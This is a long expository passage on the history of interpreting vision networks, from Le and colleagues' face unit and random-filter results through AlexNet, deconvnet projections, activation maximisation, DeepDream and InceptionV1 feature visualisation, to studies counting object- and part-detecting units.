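Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) omitted the selection in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on these frames, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input. Each of its three stages had to reconstruct its own input from its activations, and a sparsity term discouraged it from using many activations at once. Faces were not especially common in the data. A standard face-detection program found them in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled from the frames.

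Le and colleagues searched for a face detector using 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the unit's activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, and repeated all three searches on the network before training.

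| Accuracy | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit, after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The untrained network in the middle row makes the result persuasive. Its best unit beat guessing by only about two percentage points, and training added almost 15 more for faces. Le and colleagues chose the unit and the threshold on the same images they used to report accuracy, which inflates the scores of the trained and untrained networks in the same way.

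They also removed every frame in which the detection program found a face and trained the network again. The best unit then reached only 72.5%, so most of the gain came from having seen faces. Some of the rest may have nothing to do with faces, because the face pictures and the other pictures came from different collections, and a unit could respond to differences in framing or background. When Le and colleagues used 100,000 patches taken directly from the training data as simple templates for the test images, the best patch did about as well as this unit, reaching 74%.

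The name "face detector" overstates the accuracy of a unit that is wrong about more than 6,700 of 37,000 images. The cat unit is wrong about a quarter of its test set. Still, the face unit kept responding to faces when they changed size or turned to the side, at least for the ten faces used in each test. Le and colleagues also computed the image that would activate the unit most strongly, a technique known as activation maximisation. The result looked like a face, although the network had been trained without face labels.

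### Recognition with random filters

Although the best single unit in Le's untrained network was almost useless for finding faces, a whole layer of untrained units can be much more useful. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues filled a convolutional layer with random filters and trained only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the layer's pooled activations for each category and picks the category with the largest sum. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, the network was right 53% of the time. Training the filters as well raised this to only 54.2%.

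In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues worked out why. They analysed a unit that slides one filter over a region, squares the results and adds them up. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations, each with its own strength, and so is any filter. If the filter wraps around at the borders of the region, the activation is, up to a constant,

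Σ (strength of stripe pattern in filter)² × (strength of same pattern in image)²,

where the sum runs over all the stripe patterns. A random filter contains a little of everything, but one pattern will be the strongest. Suppose its strength is 2 and that of the runner-up is 1.5. The squares are 4 and 2.25, so an image with a fixed total contrast produces the highest activation by consisting of the strongest pattern alone. Moving the stripes sideways leaves the strengths unchanged, and the activation too. The unit is therefore selective for one width and orientation of stripes and tolerant of shifts, although its filter is pure noise. For ordinary convolution, which doesn't wrap around, Saxe and colleagues proved that stripes are close to the best input, and that the gap shrinks as the region grows.

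Identifying a unit's feature by searching for the image that activates it most can be misleading, because the search would return neat stripes even for a filter that has learned nothing.

Saxe and colleagues then compared trained and random filters in 11 designs with different filter sizes, pooling sizes and spacing. On grey versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include birds, cats and trucks, the best design with random filters reached 53.2% accuracy and the best with trained filters 59.5%. A linear classifier applied directly to the pixels reached 28.2%, so random filters provided 25 of the 31 percentage points gained by the best trained network. Training improved every design, but many trained networks did worse than random ones with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a larger random layer reached 95.2%, slightly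 above the 94.4% that Jarrett and colleagues had obtained with a trained convolutional network.

Sharing the filters across the image explains only part of this. When Saxe and colleagues put a different random filter at every position, accuracy fell by 3.8 points on grey NORB images and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but stayed well above the score for raw pixels. The number of units also matters, and Coates, Lee and Ng argued in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) that it may matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth of the network.

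A network can therefore recognise objects fairly well even when its hidden units have hardly changed, because the final layer can be trained to classify from them. Later theorists called this the lazy regime. Accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned any features. Saxe and colleagues recommended reporting the score with random weights next to the trained one, as Le's group did for its face unit. The evidence from Saxe's group came mostly from networks with a single layer of filters, and they left open how far it would extend to deeper ones.

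### Why random weights made deep networks hard to train

When random layers are stacked, the signal can fade before it reaches the top layer. The starting weights should be small, but how small they are matters a great deal.

Take a ReLU unit with *n* inputs, whose weights are random with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. Call the average squared activation in a layer its signal power. In the unit's total input, the positive and negative cross-terms cancel on average, so the average square of the total is *n* × *s*² times the power of the layer below. ReLU replaces the negative half of the totals with 0, which halves it:

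power of this layer = ½ × *n* × *s*² × power of the layer below.

With 1,000 inputs and a spread of 0.01, the factor is ½ × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.05. After five layers it is 0.05⁵, or about 3 parts in 10 million. The activations scale with the square root of this, so they are about 1,800 times smaller than the inputs. Any difference between a photograph of a bird and one of a truck shrinks with them, so the output is nearly the same for both.

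The error signal also shrinks during the backward pass, because it is multiplied by the same weights and half of the ReLU units block it. Each weight's slope is the product of an activation and an error signal. The activations are tiny by the last layer, and the error signal is tiny by the time it gets back to the first, so if all the layers have the same width, the slopes are about equally small in every layer.

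Larger weights overshoot. A spread of 0.1 gives a factor of 5 per layer, and the power grows 3,125-fold over five layers. To keep it constant, the factor has to be 1, so

*s*² = 2/*n*.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* for networks built from ReLU units. For 1,000 inputs it gives a spread of about 0.045, only four and a half times the value that made the signal vanish.

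Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, had already derived a rule for activation functions that are symmetrical about 0, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Near 0 these functions pass the total on almost unchanged, so there is no halving. A constant signal on the way up requires *n*_in × *s*² = 1, where *n*_in is the number of units in the layer below. A constant error signal on the way down requires *n*_out × *s*² = 1, where *n*_out is the number of units in the layer that the weights lead to. Both can hold only if the layers are equally wide. Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise

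*s*² = 2/(*n*_in + *n*_out).

Until then, researchers usually drew weights evenly between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*. That makes *n* × *s*² equal to 1/3, so 1/243 of the power remains after five layers.

They tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers. The first task was to name the shapes in artificial images of one or two triangles, ellipses and parallelograms, which could overlap. With tanh, the new starting weights cut the error from 27.2% to 15.6%. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the error fell only from 55.9% to 52.9%, so better starting weights helped but were not enough for these networks to recognize photographs well.

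Logistic units did much worse, with an error of 82.6% on the shapes, and a fading signal was only part of the reason. Early in training, the activations in the top hidden layer vary in ways that have little to do with the right answer. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the output unit therefore relies on its biases at first, and that the error pushes the top layer's activations towards 0, which reduces their effect on the output. A tanh unit at 0 is in the middle of its range and learns easily, but a logistic unit at 0 is at the bottom of its range, so it blocks the error signal to all the layers beneath it. A network with four hidden layers recovered from this after a long delay, but one with five never did.

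Pretrained networks did not get stuck in this way because their lower layers already carried useful information about the image when training with labels began. This helps explain why layer-by-layer pretraining was so influential after 2006. Pretraining still helped when Le's group trained a network to sort ImageNet pictures into about 22,000 categories. The network reached 15.8% accuracy after pretraining, compared with 13.6% from random weights.

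The advantage of pretraining shrank as researchers changed the units. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot and his co-authors reported that networks of ReLU units could perform best without pretraining, given enough labelled images. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* in 2011 and posted it in 2016. They began by noting that recent results suggested pretraining added little once a network had the right activation functions.

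### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on more than a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The network, later known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, had 60 million adjustable numbers and started from random weights with no pretraining. Like Hinton's imaginary bird network, it received only a category label with each photograph.

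Krizhevsky and colleagues used five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. On new photographs, the network's top-ranked category was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right category was missing from its top five 17.0% of the time. The second figure, called the top-5 error, became the usual measure. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reduced it to 4.94% on the 2012 version of the ImageNet test, using deeper networks that also started from random weights. An earlier estimate of a person's top-5 error was 5.1%.

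AlexNet's weights started with a spread of 0.01, the value that nearly erased the signal in the calculation for 1,000 inputs. Krizhevsky and colleagues compensated by starting the biases in most of the hidden layers at 1 instead of 0. This made the units' totals positive from the beginning, even when the signal from below was weak, so ReLU did not block the error on its way down. They wrote that this sped up the early stages of learning.

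The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The filters act directly on pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small colour pictures. These pictures are noise before training, but afterwards many show edges or stripes at various orientations and widths, and others show blobs of colour, such as green beside pink. Krizhevsky and colleagues had divided the network between two graphics processors, with few connections between the halves. The filters on one processor came out mostly without colour and those on the other mostly coloured. The wiring caused this split, which appeared in every run whatever the random starting weights, but chance determined which processor got the coloured filters.

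AlexNet's filters are too large to have arisen by chance, as Hinton's six-weight edge detector could. A grid of 11 by 11 pixels has 121 weights even in a single colour, and the odds of any particular pattern of signs are 1 in 2¹²¹. AlexNet learned filters similar to those in the earlier experiments, but it learned them from category labels, without the sparsity term and input reconstruction that had produced the earlier edges. The most likely common cause is the photographs, in which edges describe a patch compactly and are also useful evidence about what the patch belongs to.

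This is much better evidence of learning than the lower error rate, which a network with partly random features might also have achieved. But it concerns only the first layer, whose filters are too small to cover a beak in most photographs of birds.

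## The first pictures of what middle layers respond to (2009 to 2017)

The weights of a beak unit in a higher layer apply to other units instead of pixels, so they don't form a small picture as the weights of AlexNet's first-layer filters do. Lee and colleagues had drawn their higher features by adding up the filters of the layer below, each in proportion to the weight connecting it to the higher unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that this method leaves out the activation functions between layers, and that keeping only the strongest connections can give a misleading picture.

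Between 2009 and 2017, researchers developed two better methods for seeing what a unit in a middle layer responds to. In one, they took a photograph that activated the unit and worked backwards to the pixels responsible. In the other, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the unit was highly active.

### Projecting an activation back onto a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network much like AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They then attached a "deconvolutional network", or deconvnet, which runs the same layers in reverse with the same weights and has no training of its own. To find what caused one activation in one photograph, the method goes through these steps:

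1. Run the photograph through the network. At each pooling step, record which position in each neighbourhood had the largest activation.
2. Set every other activation in the chosen unit's layer to 0.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position, with zeros around it.
4. Apply ReLU.
5. Send each value down the unit's incoming connections, multiplied by their weights, and add up what arrives at each position in the layer below.
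6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the values reach the pixels.

Hinton's hand-wired beak unit has an activation of 4.4 for a complete point. Its six weights are all +1, so each of the six edge units receives 4.4. Each edge unit then adds 4.4 to the pixels on its bright side and subtracts 4.4 from those on its dark side. This draws a point where the beak was, without the surrounding leaves and sky.

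The deconvnet can draw edges that were missing from the photograph. If one of the six pieces of edge in the same example is missing, the beak unit still has an activation of 2, and the deconvnet sends 2 to all six edge units, including the one that was off. The drawing then shows a complete point where the photograph had a broken one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as backpropagation continued down to the pixels, except at the ReLU steps. There, the deconvnet blocks only negative signals, while backpropagation blocks the signal at any unit that was off in the forward pass, so it would leave the missing piece blank.

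For each unit, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine crops that activated it most strongly in photographs they had kept out of training, and displayed each crop next to its projection. The nine crops for one layer-5 unit seem to have little in common, but the projections show that the unit responds to the grass in the background.

To check the projections, they moved a grey square across three photographs. When the square covered the region shown in a projection, the unit's activity fell sharply. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest layer-5 unit responded to the dog's face, and hiding the face changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest unit responded to the car's lettering, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. The most active unit is therefore not always the one that matters most to the answer.

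Another experiment tested whether the network responds similarly to the same part, such as an eye, in different animals. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in pictures of five dogs and recorded which layer-5 activations rose and which fell. They scored how much these changes disagreed from dog to dog. The score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. Five dogs is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the layer as a whole carries information about eyes and noses, which doesn't require any single unit to be an eye detector.

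### The five convolutional layers of an AlexNet-type network

The projections become more complicated from layer to layer. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, units in layer 2 respond to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Units in layer 3 respond to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 is more category-specific, and has one unit that responds to dogs' faces and another that responds to birds' legs. In layer 5, units respond to whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The unit for birds' legs resembles the chicken's-foot detector in Hinton's sketch, though Zeiler and Fergus named no unit for beaks.

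The pictures also exposed problems in AlexNet's design. Its first-layer filters were a mixture of very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between. Its second layer showed artefacts that Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's stride, which is the distance a filter moves between positions. They reduced the stride from four pixels to two and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and the network became more accurate.

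*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced a program that displays a similar network's activations live as a person moves objects in front of a webcam. The network's fifth layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 map of activations. Unit 151 responded to the faces of humans, a cat and lions, even when their size, pose or lighting changed. Other units in layers 4 and 5 responded to text, flowers and fruit. Neither "face" nor "text" is among the 1,000 categories the network was trained to recognize. Yosinski and colleagues suggested that it learns to detect them anyway because they are partial evidence for the categories it does have. They also noted that not every unit corresponds to a natural part.

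### Snapshots during training

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 70 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, which took about 12 days on one graphics processor. For a random selection of units in each layer, they found the training picture that activated each unit most strongly and projected that activation back to the pixels. They did this after epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64.

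The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs. This order is plausible, because an upper unit can't settle while the units that feed it are still changing.

The epoch numbers are less general than the order, because Zeiler and Fergus lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress on held-out photographs stalled, and a different schedule would probably have given different numbers. Each snapshot also shows only the photograph that activates the unit most strongly, so a small change in the unit can look large if another photograph then activates it more strongly. The series also misses the very beginning of training. The network adjusted its weights after every 128 pictures, so it had made about 10,000 updates by the end of the first epoch.

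### Adjusting pixels instead of weights

Erhan and colleagues introduced the second method, activation maximisation, which Le's group later used to produce its picture of a face. The method holds the network's weights fixed and changes a picture's pixels to raise the activation of one unit. Backpropagation calculates how that activation changes with each pixel, just as it calculates during training how the error changes with each weight so that the weights can be adjusted to reduce the error.

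The aim is to find the image *x* that maximises

*a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit and *R*(*x*) is a penalty for images with unwanted properties. Such a penalty is called a regulariser. Simonyan and colleagues used

*R*(*x*) = *λ* × (sum of the squared pixel values),

where *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. Erhan's group had no penalty but kept the sum of squares fixed, rescaling the image after every step to match the average training image.

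Even the simplest unit needs some limit of this kind. In Hinton's six-pixel edge unit, the slope for each pixel is just that pixel's weight, *w*ᵢ, however bright the pixel already is. Without a limit, the left pixels would get brighter and the right ones darker forever. With Simonyan's penalty, the slope for pixel *p*ᵢ becomes *w*ᵢ − 2*λp*ᵢ, which is 0 when

*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/(2*λ*).

If pixel values are measured from mid-grey, the process stops at a bright column beside a dark one, which is a picture of the filter itself. For a unit in a higher layer no such formula is available, and the search has to go step by step. The version that Yosinski and colleagues used works as follows:

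1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run a forward pass and read off the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Run a backward pass to get the slope for every pixel.
4. Add a small multiple of its slope to each pixel.
5. Apply a regularising operation, such as a slight blur.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Each round replaces *x* with *r*(*x* + *η* × slope), where *η* is the step size and *r* is the operation in step 5. Shrinking every pixel value by a small percentage has almost the same effect as Simonyan's penalty. Blurring is easier to write as an operation than as a penalty.

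Erhan and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of 12 by 12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs. The search produced rough digit shapes for some third-layer units in the digit networks, and corners for some higher units in the networks trained on photographs. They started the search from nine different random images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same picture. Each picture mostly activated the unit it came from rather than the other units they tested it on. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same picture. They suspected that larger images were too varied for a single picture to describe a unit.

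Simonyan's group applied the method to the outputs of a network trained on ImageNet. The network computes a score for each category, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a step called softmax. The group maximised a category's score because its probability can also rise when other categories' scores fall. For example, if "bird" and "truck" are the only categories and both score 2, the probability of "bird" is 50%. Lowering the score for "truck" to 0 raises that probability to 88% without adding anything birdlike to the image. When the group tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less distinct.

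### Why the plain method produces noise

Activation maximisation on a large image network usually produces fine-grained noise when the regulariser is weak or absent. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported that the method quickly produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with over 99.99% confidence.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Yosinski's images had 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 adjustable values. Suppose the slope of an output score is only 0.01 for each value, and the search moves each by 0.02 in the helpful direction. If the slopes stay the same, the score rises by

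154,587 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 31,

though no single pixel has changed enough for a person to notice. A faint pattern across the whole image can therefore do more than a well-drawn beak.

That doesn't explain why the pattern is fine-grained. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, pointed to strides and pooling, while admitting that they did not fully understand the effect. Take a row of pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. Every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter, and the others fall under only one. If all the weights are equal, the slopes along the row are

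1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, ...

whatever the unit above responds to. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of four, so along each row or column a pixel falls under three positions or two. Over the whole grid, the number of overlapping positions varies between four and nine. Each round of the search adds a little of this grid to the image.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively proposed another explanation, based on the weights leading out of the first layer. On ordinary photographs, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. For a second-layer unit to make equal use of both on photographs, its weights from the fine filters must be about 17 times as large. During the search, raising a fine filter's activation by 1 therefore raises the unit's activation about 17 times as much as raising a coarse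 filter's activation by 1, so the slopes are steeper for fine detail.

### Blurring, random shifts and a different set of coordinates

Blurring directly reduces fine detail. Nguyen's group blurred the image slightly after every step, and Yosinski's group did so every fourth step in their preferred version. Olah and colleagues noted that blurring also weakens the sharp edges that a unit may really respond to. A filter that smooths flat areas but preserves strong edges helps a little.

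Yosinski's group also tried two ways of clearing the background. One set the pixels closest to mid-grey to exactly mid-grey. The other did the same to the pixels that contributed least to the activation, estimating each contribution as the pixel's value times its slope. Without such a step, patterns tend to fill the unit's whole receptive field, because almost every pixel can raise the activation slightly.

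With random shifts, the program moves the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, and it may also rotate or resize it slightly. A pattern then loses its advantage if it activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the filters' positions. In the row example, shifting the image by one pixel turns the slopes 1, 2, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 2, 1. Over many shifts, the slope at every pixel averages 1.5, and the grid disappears. Shifts affect a beak much less, because it still looks like a beak when moved by one pixel.

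*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested several of these remedies on networks trained for a different purpose. Combining blurring with random shifts and resizing worked best, but some of the fine patterns caused by strides remained.

The largest improvement in *Feature Visualization* came from adjusting the strengths of the image's striped patterns instead of its pixels, and rescaling those strengths. Saxe's group had used the same kind of description to analyse random filters. Olah and colleagues rescaled the strengths because fine stripes are much weaker in photographs than broad ones. Suppose the program stores a number *q* for each pattern and multiplies it by a scale *s* to get the pattern's strength. The slope for *q* is then *s* times the slope for the strength, and any change in *q* is multiplied by *s* again to give the change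 in strength. If *s* is 1 for broad stripes and 0.1 for fine ones, ordinary gradient steps change the fine stripes only a hundredth as fast for the same slope.

This slows the growth of fine detail but doesn't prevent it. The best possible image is the same as before, but the search takes a different route and may end at a different local maximum. Olah's group made a similar correction for colours, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. They couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only made the search faster or also led it to different pictures. Most of their images took 2,560 steps, with two random shifts, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a resizing of up to 5% at each step.

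A stronger remedy is to train another network to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can produce. The results look most like photographs, but Olah's group warned that it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. A realistic beak could appear because the unit responds to beaks, or because the unit responds to bird heads in general and the generator always produces them with beaks.

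Hand-made regularisers raise the same problem to a lesser degree. Yosinski's group tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognisable images and complemented one another, so their method was partly a search for pictures that people find meaningful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that different regularisers give significantly different images, that many units give no interpretable pattern, and that people "cherry-pick" the examples they publish. Yosinski's group chose the main examples by hand, but they also printed one image for every filter in all five convolutional layers. Olah's group published pictures of every unit in nine layers of their network, so readers can also see the ones that make no sense. Experiments from 2018 onwards tested how much such pictures help people predict what a unit will do.

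### DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka applied the method to whole layers in *Inceptionism* (June 2015), usually starting from a photograph instead of noise. Two weeks later they released the code as DeepDream, which let users choose the photograph, the layer, the number of steps and how far to zoom in between steps.

The method maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. The slope of *h*² is 2*h*, so units that are already more active get a stronger push. If a cloud gives a bird unit an activation of 3 and a truck unit an activation of 1, the bird unit gets three times as strong a push. The cloud becomes slightly more birdlike, which activates the bird unit more and strengthens the push again. Mordvintsev and colleagues described this as a feedback loop that ends with a detailed bird appearing in the sky.

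What appears depends on the chosen layer and the training data. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers add complicated shapes or whole objects. A network trained mostly on animals filled clouds with animals. The birds show that something in the network can produce a bird's appearance when amplified, but not which units are responsible.

In the same post, Mordvintsev's group generated images for the category "dumbbell", and a weightlifter's arm kept appearing in them. They suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) contains a similar case, in which a search for images of the category "reel", meaning a fishing reel, started from a photograph of a fish and added more fish instead of reels.

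### From textures to beaks in InceptionV1

The most complete set of pictures from this period comes from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet that is considerably deeper than AlexNet. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post announcing a longer article of the same name, describes the network's layers as detecting edges, then textures, then patterns and then parts of objects. The article's appendix covers nine layers, from 3a to 5b, and gives short labels to selected examples.

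| Layer | Labels for selected units | General description |
|---|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | none | textures within a small area |
| 4a | bookshelves; dog eyes; text, rivets; birds | complex patterns and some parts of objects |
| 4b | architecture; fluffy rope; trees; billiard balls | parts, sometimes with their surroundings |
| 4c | palm trees; wheels; dogs on leash; houses | many wheel detectors |
| 4d | dog snouts; primates; snake heads; restaurant dishes | more specific parts, and some unrelated mixtures |
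| 4e | turtle shells; ice cream and bread; cat fur; sombreros | particular species, and more mixtures |
| 5a | candles; balls; brass instruments; traffic lights | specific subjects, but pictures that are harder to read |
| 5b | none | mostly collages without a clear meaning |

Layer 4d, where the dog snouts and snake heads appear, also has a unit labelled "bird beaks". The label is a comment beside unit 479, one of 528 in the layer, in example code for reproducing the article's pictures. This unit is much closer to Hinton's prediction than AlexNet's first-layer edges are, because the network had only category labels to learn from and the unit is well below the output.

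The order of the layers fits Hinton's sketch less well. His network detects a beak first and a bird two layers later, but in InceptionV1 the label "birds" appears in layer 4a, three layers before "bird beaks". The labels, each one or two words describing how the pictures looked to someone, may be too loose to compare. A unit in 4a could respond to a feathery texture or a rounded outline and still reasonably be labelled "birds". Nobody had yet marked the beaks in a set of photographs and measured how reliably unit 479 responded to them.

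The pictures are easiest to interpret in the middle of the network, and Olah's group recommended starting with layer 4c. By 5b, closer to the output, single units no longer seemed to them to correspond to meaningful ideas. Units that respond to more than one kind of thing also become more common in later layers. One in 4e responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have similar shapes.

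### Real photographs beside synthetic images

By 2017, researchers often showed a unit's synthetic images together with its dataset examples, the real photographs or crops that activate the unit most. Each kind of picture can correct mistakes that viewers would make from the other alone.

Dataset examples can't show whether a unit responds to beaks or to the eyes and feathers that usually accompany them. Synthetic images optimized to activate the unit can help, because adding an eye won't increase the activation of a unit that responds only to beaks. If eyes keep appearing in these images, the unit probably responds to them too. Olah and colleagues considered this the main reason for using synthetic images.

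A unit's highest-ranking photographs can also leave out something that activates it. The nine photographs that most strongly activated unit 2 in the fifth layer of Yosinski's network all contained dogs' faces, but the unit also responded to flowers printed on a blanket in front of the webcam. Some of its synthetic images contained traces of flowers too.

Synthetic images have the opposite failing, because the search tends to produce one extreme example. For unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, a single search gave an image with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. To get more variety, Olah's group generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the quantity they were maximising. For each image, the program first computes a table

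*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of unit *i* × activation of unit *j*),

where the sum runs over all positions in a layer. The table records which features occur together, but not where, so moving the same curve to another corner doesn't count as variety. The diversity term is

−Σ (similarity of *G*ₐ and *G*_b),

summed over every ordered pair of different images *a* and *b*. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if their entries are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no entries in common. Four images with identical tables therefore score −12, and four with nothing in common score 0.

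With this term, some of the images for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples supported the idea that the unit responds to this texture. They included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Another unit, in layer 5a, responded to several kinds of ball.

Forcing the images apart can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. Real photographs help to identify these details. For example, diverse images of unit 55 in layer 4e contained cats, foxes and cars. Cars also appeared among the dataset examples, so Olah's group concluded that they were not stray details and that the unit responds to both animal faces and car bodies.

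Another advantage of photographs is that they can show a unit's weaker responses as well as its strongest. A beak unit's top nine pictures could all be birds even if thorns and pencil tips activated it half as strongly, and a person would have to look further down the ranking to find that out.

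## Counting the units that detect beaks, wheels and other parts (2014 to 2020)

The label "bird beaks" on unit 479 of InceptionV1 is based on someone's impression of a few pictures. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers tried to replace such impressions with counts. Some showed people outside the field the images that activated each unit most strongly and asked what the images had in common. Others compared the unit's activations with objects and parts that people had outlined in photographs. The share of units given a name ranged from 7% to 76%, mainly because researchers in different studies asked different questions about each unit.

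### Object detectors in a network that names scenes

An early count, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), covered units that detect whole objects. They trained a network of AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as offices, restaurants and streets. Each photograph was labeled only with its kind of scene, not with the objects in it. For comparison, they used a network of the same design trained on ImageNet.

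They chose scenes because it is hard to say in advance which parts an object recogniser ought to learn. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because those parts do different things and have names, but some other division might be just as good for recognition. A scene such as a bedroom divides more naturally, into a bed, a lamp, walls and so on.

To check whether the network relied on objects, the researchers took photographs that it classified correctly and in which people had outlined every object. They deleted one object at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct answer, and stopped when the network's answer became wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs, walls in 28% and windows in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore photographs.

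They then measured how much of the image affects each unit. A unit in the last convolutional layer can respond to a square 195 pixels wide. In each of the images that activated a unit most strongly, they covered a small patch at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed. The region that affected the activation was only about 72 pixels wide on average, so they could crop the images to what the unit was responding to.

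Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 60 of these cut-down images for each unit. They described the common theme in a word or phrase and marked the images that did not fit. They also classed the theme as a colour or simple element, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. In every layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Simple elements and colours were most common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. The ImageNet network had more part detectors than the scene network, with the highest proportion around the fourth convolutional layer.

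In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. In the same layer of the ImageNet network, fifteen units responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as legs and bodies.

Zhou and colleagues considered whether the scene network had detectors for these objects in particular because they were common or because they were useful for recognizing scenes. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears and 0.84 with how many kinds of scene it is the best clue to. Training that reduces error should favor useful objects, since walls are everywhere indoors but do little to distinguish a bedroom from a kitchen. By the same reasoning, a network should acquire a beak detector only if beaks help to separate the categories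 in its labels. Feathers or a background of sky may be enough to tell birds from trucks.

People chose each unit's theme while looking at the 60 images that activated it most strongly. A unit could therefore be named "lamp" even if it missed most lamps and responded moderately to windows. Zhou and colleagues also compared units with outlined objects, and many units did well. But they were mainly interested in objects, which are much larger than parts such as beaks.

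### Turning a unit into a part detector

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested directly whether networks learn to detect parts of objects. They argued that earlier claims rested on looking at pictures. They used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of many objects, and kept 123 parts, including bird beaks, from 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then trained further to detect 20 kinds of object.

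They turned a unit into a detector for one part as follows:

1. Crop the photograph to a single object, such as a bird, and run it through the network.
2. Treat every local peak in the unit's map as a detection, with the activation as its score.
3. Convert each detection into a rectangular box, using a formula fitted to that unit and that part.
4. Remove duplicate boxes.
5. Count a box as correct if the area it shares with the box around an outlined part is at least 0.4 of the area that the two cover together.

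The third step is necessary because the receptive field of a layer 5 unit is a square covering most of the bird, which would never match a beak even if the unit responded to beaks perfectly. The formula predicts the centre, width and height of the part's box from the position of the peak and the nine activations at and around it. A unit that always peaks slightly behind the beak can therefore still count as a beak detector. This step raised the average score of the best single units in layer 5 from 7.7% to 22.7%.

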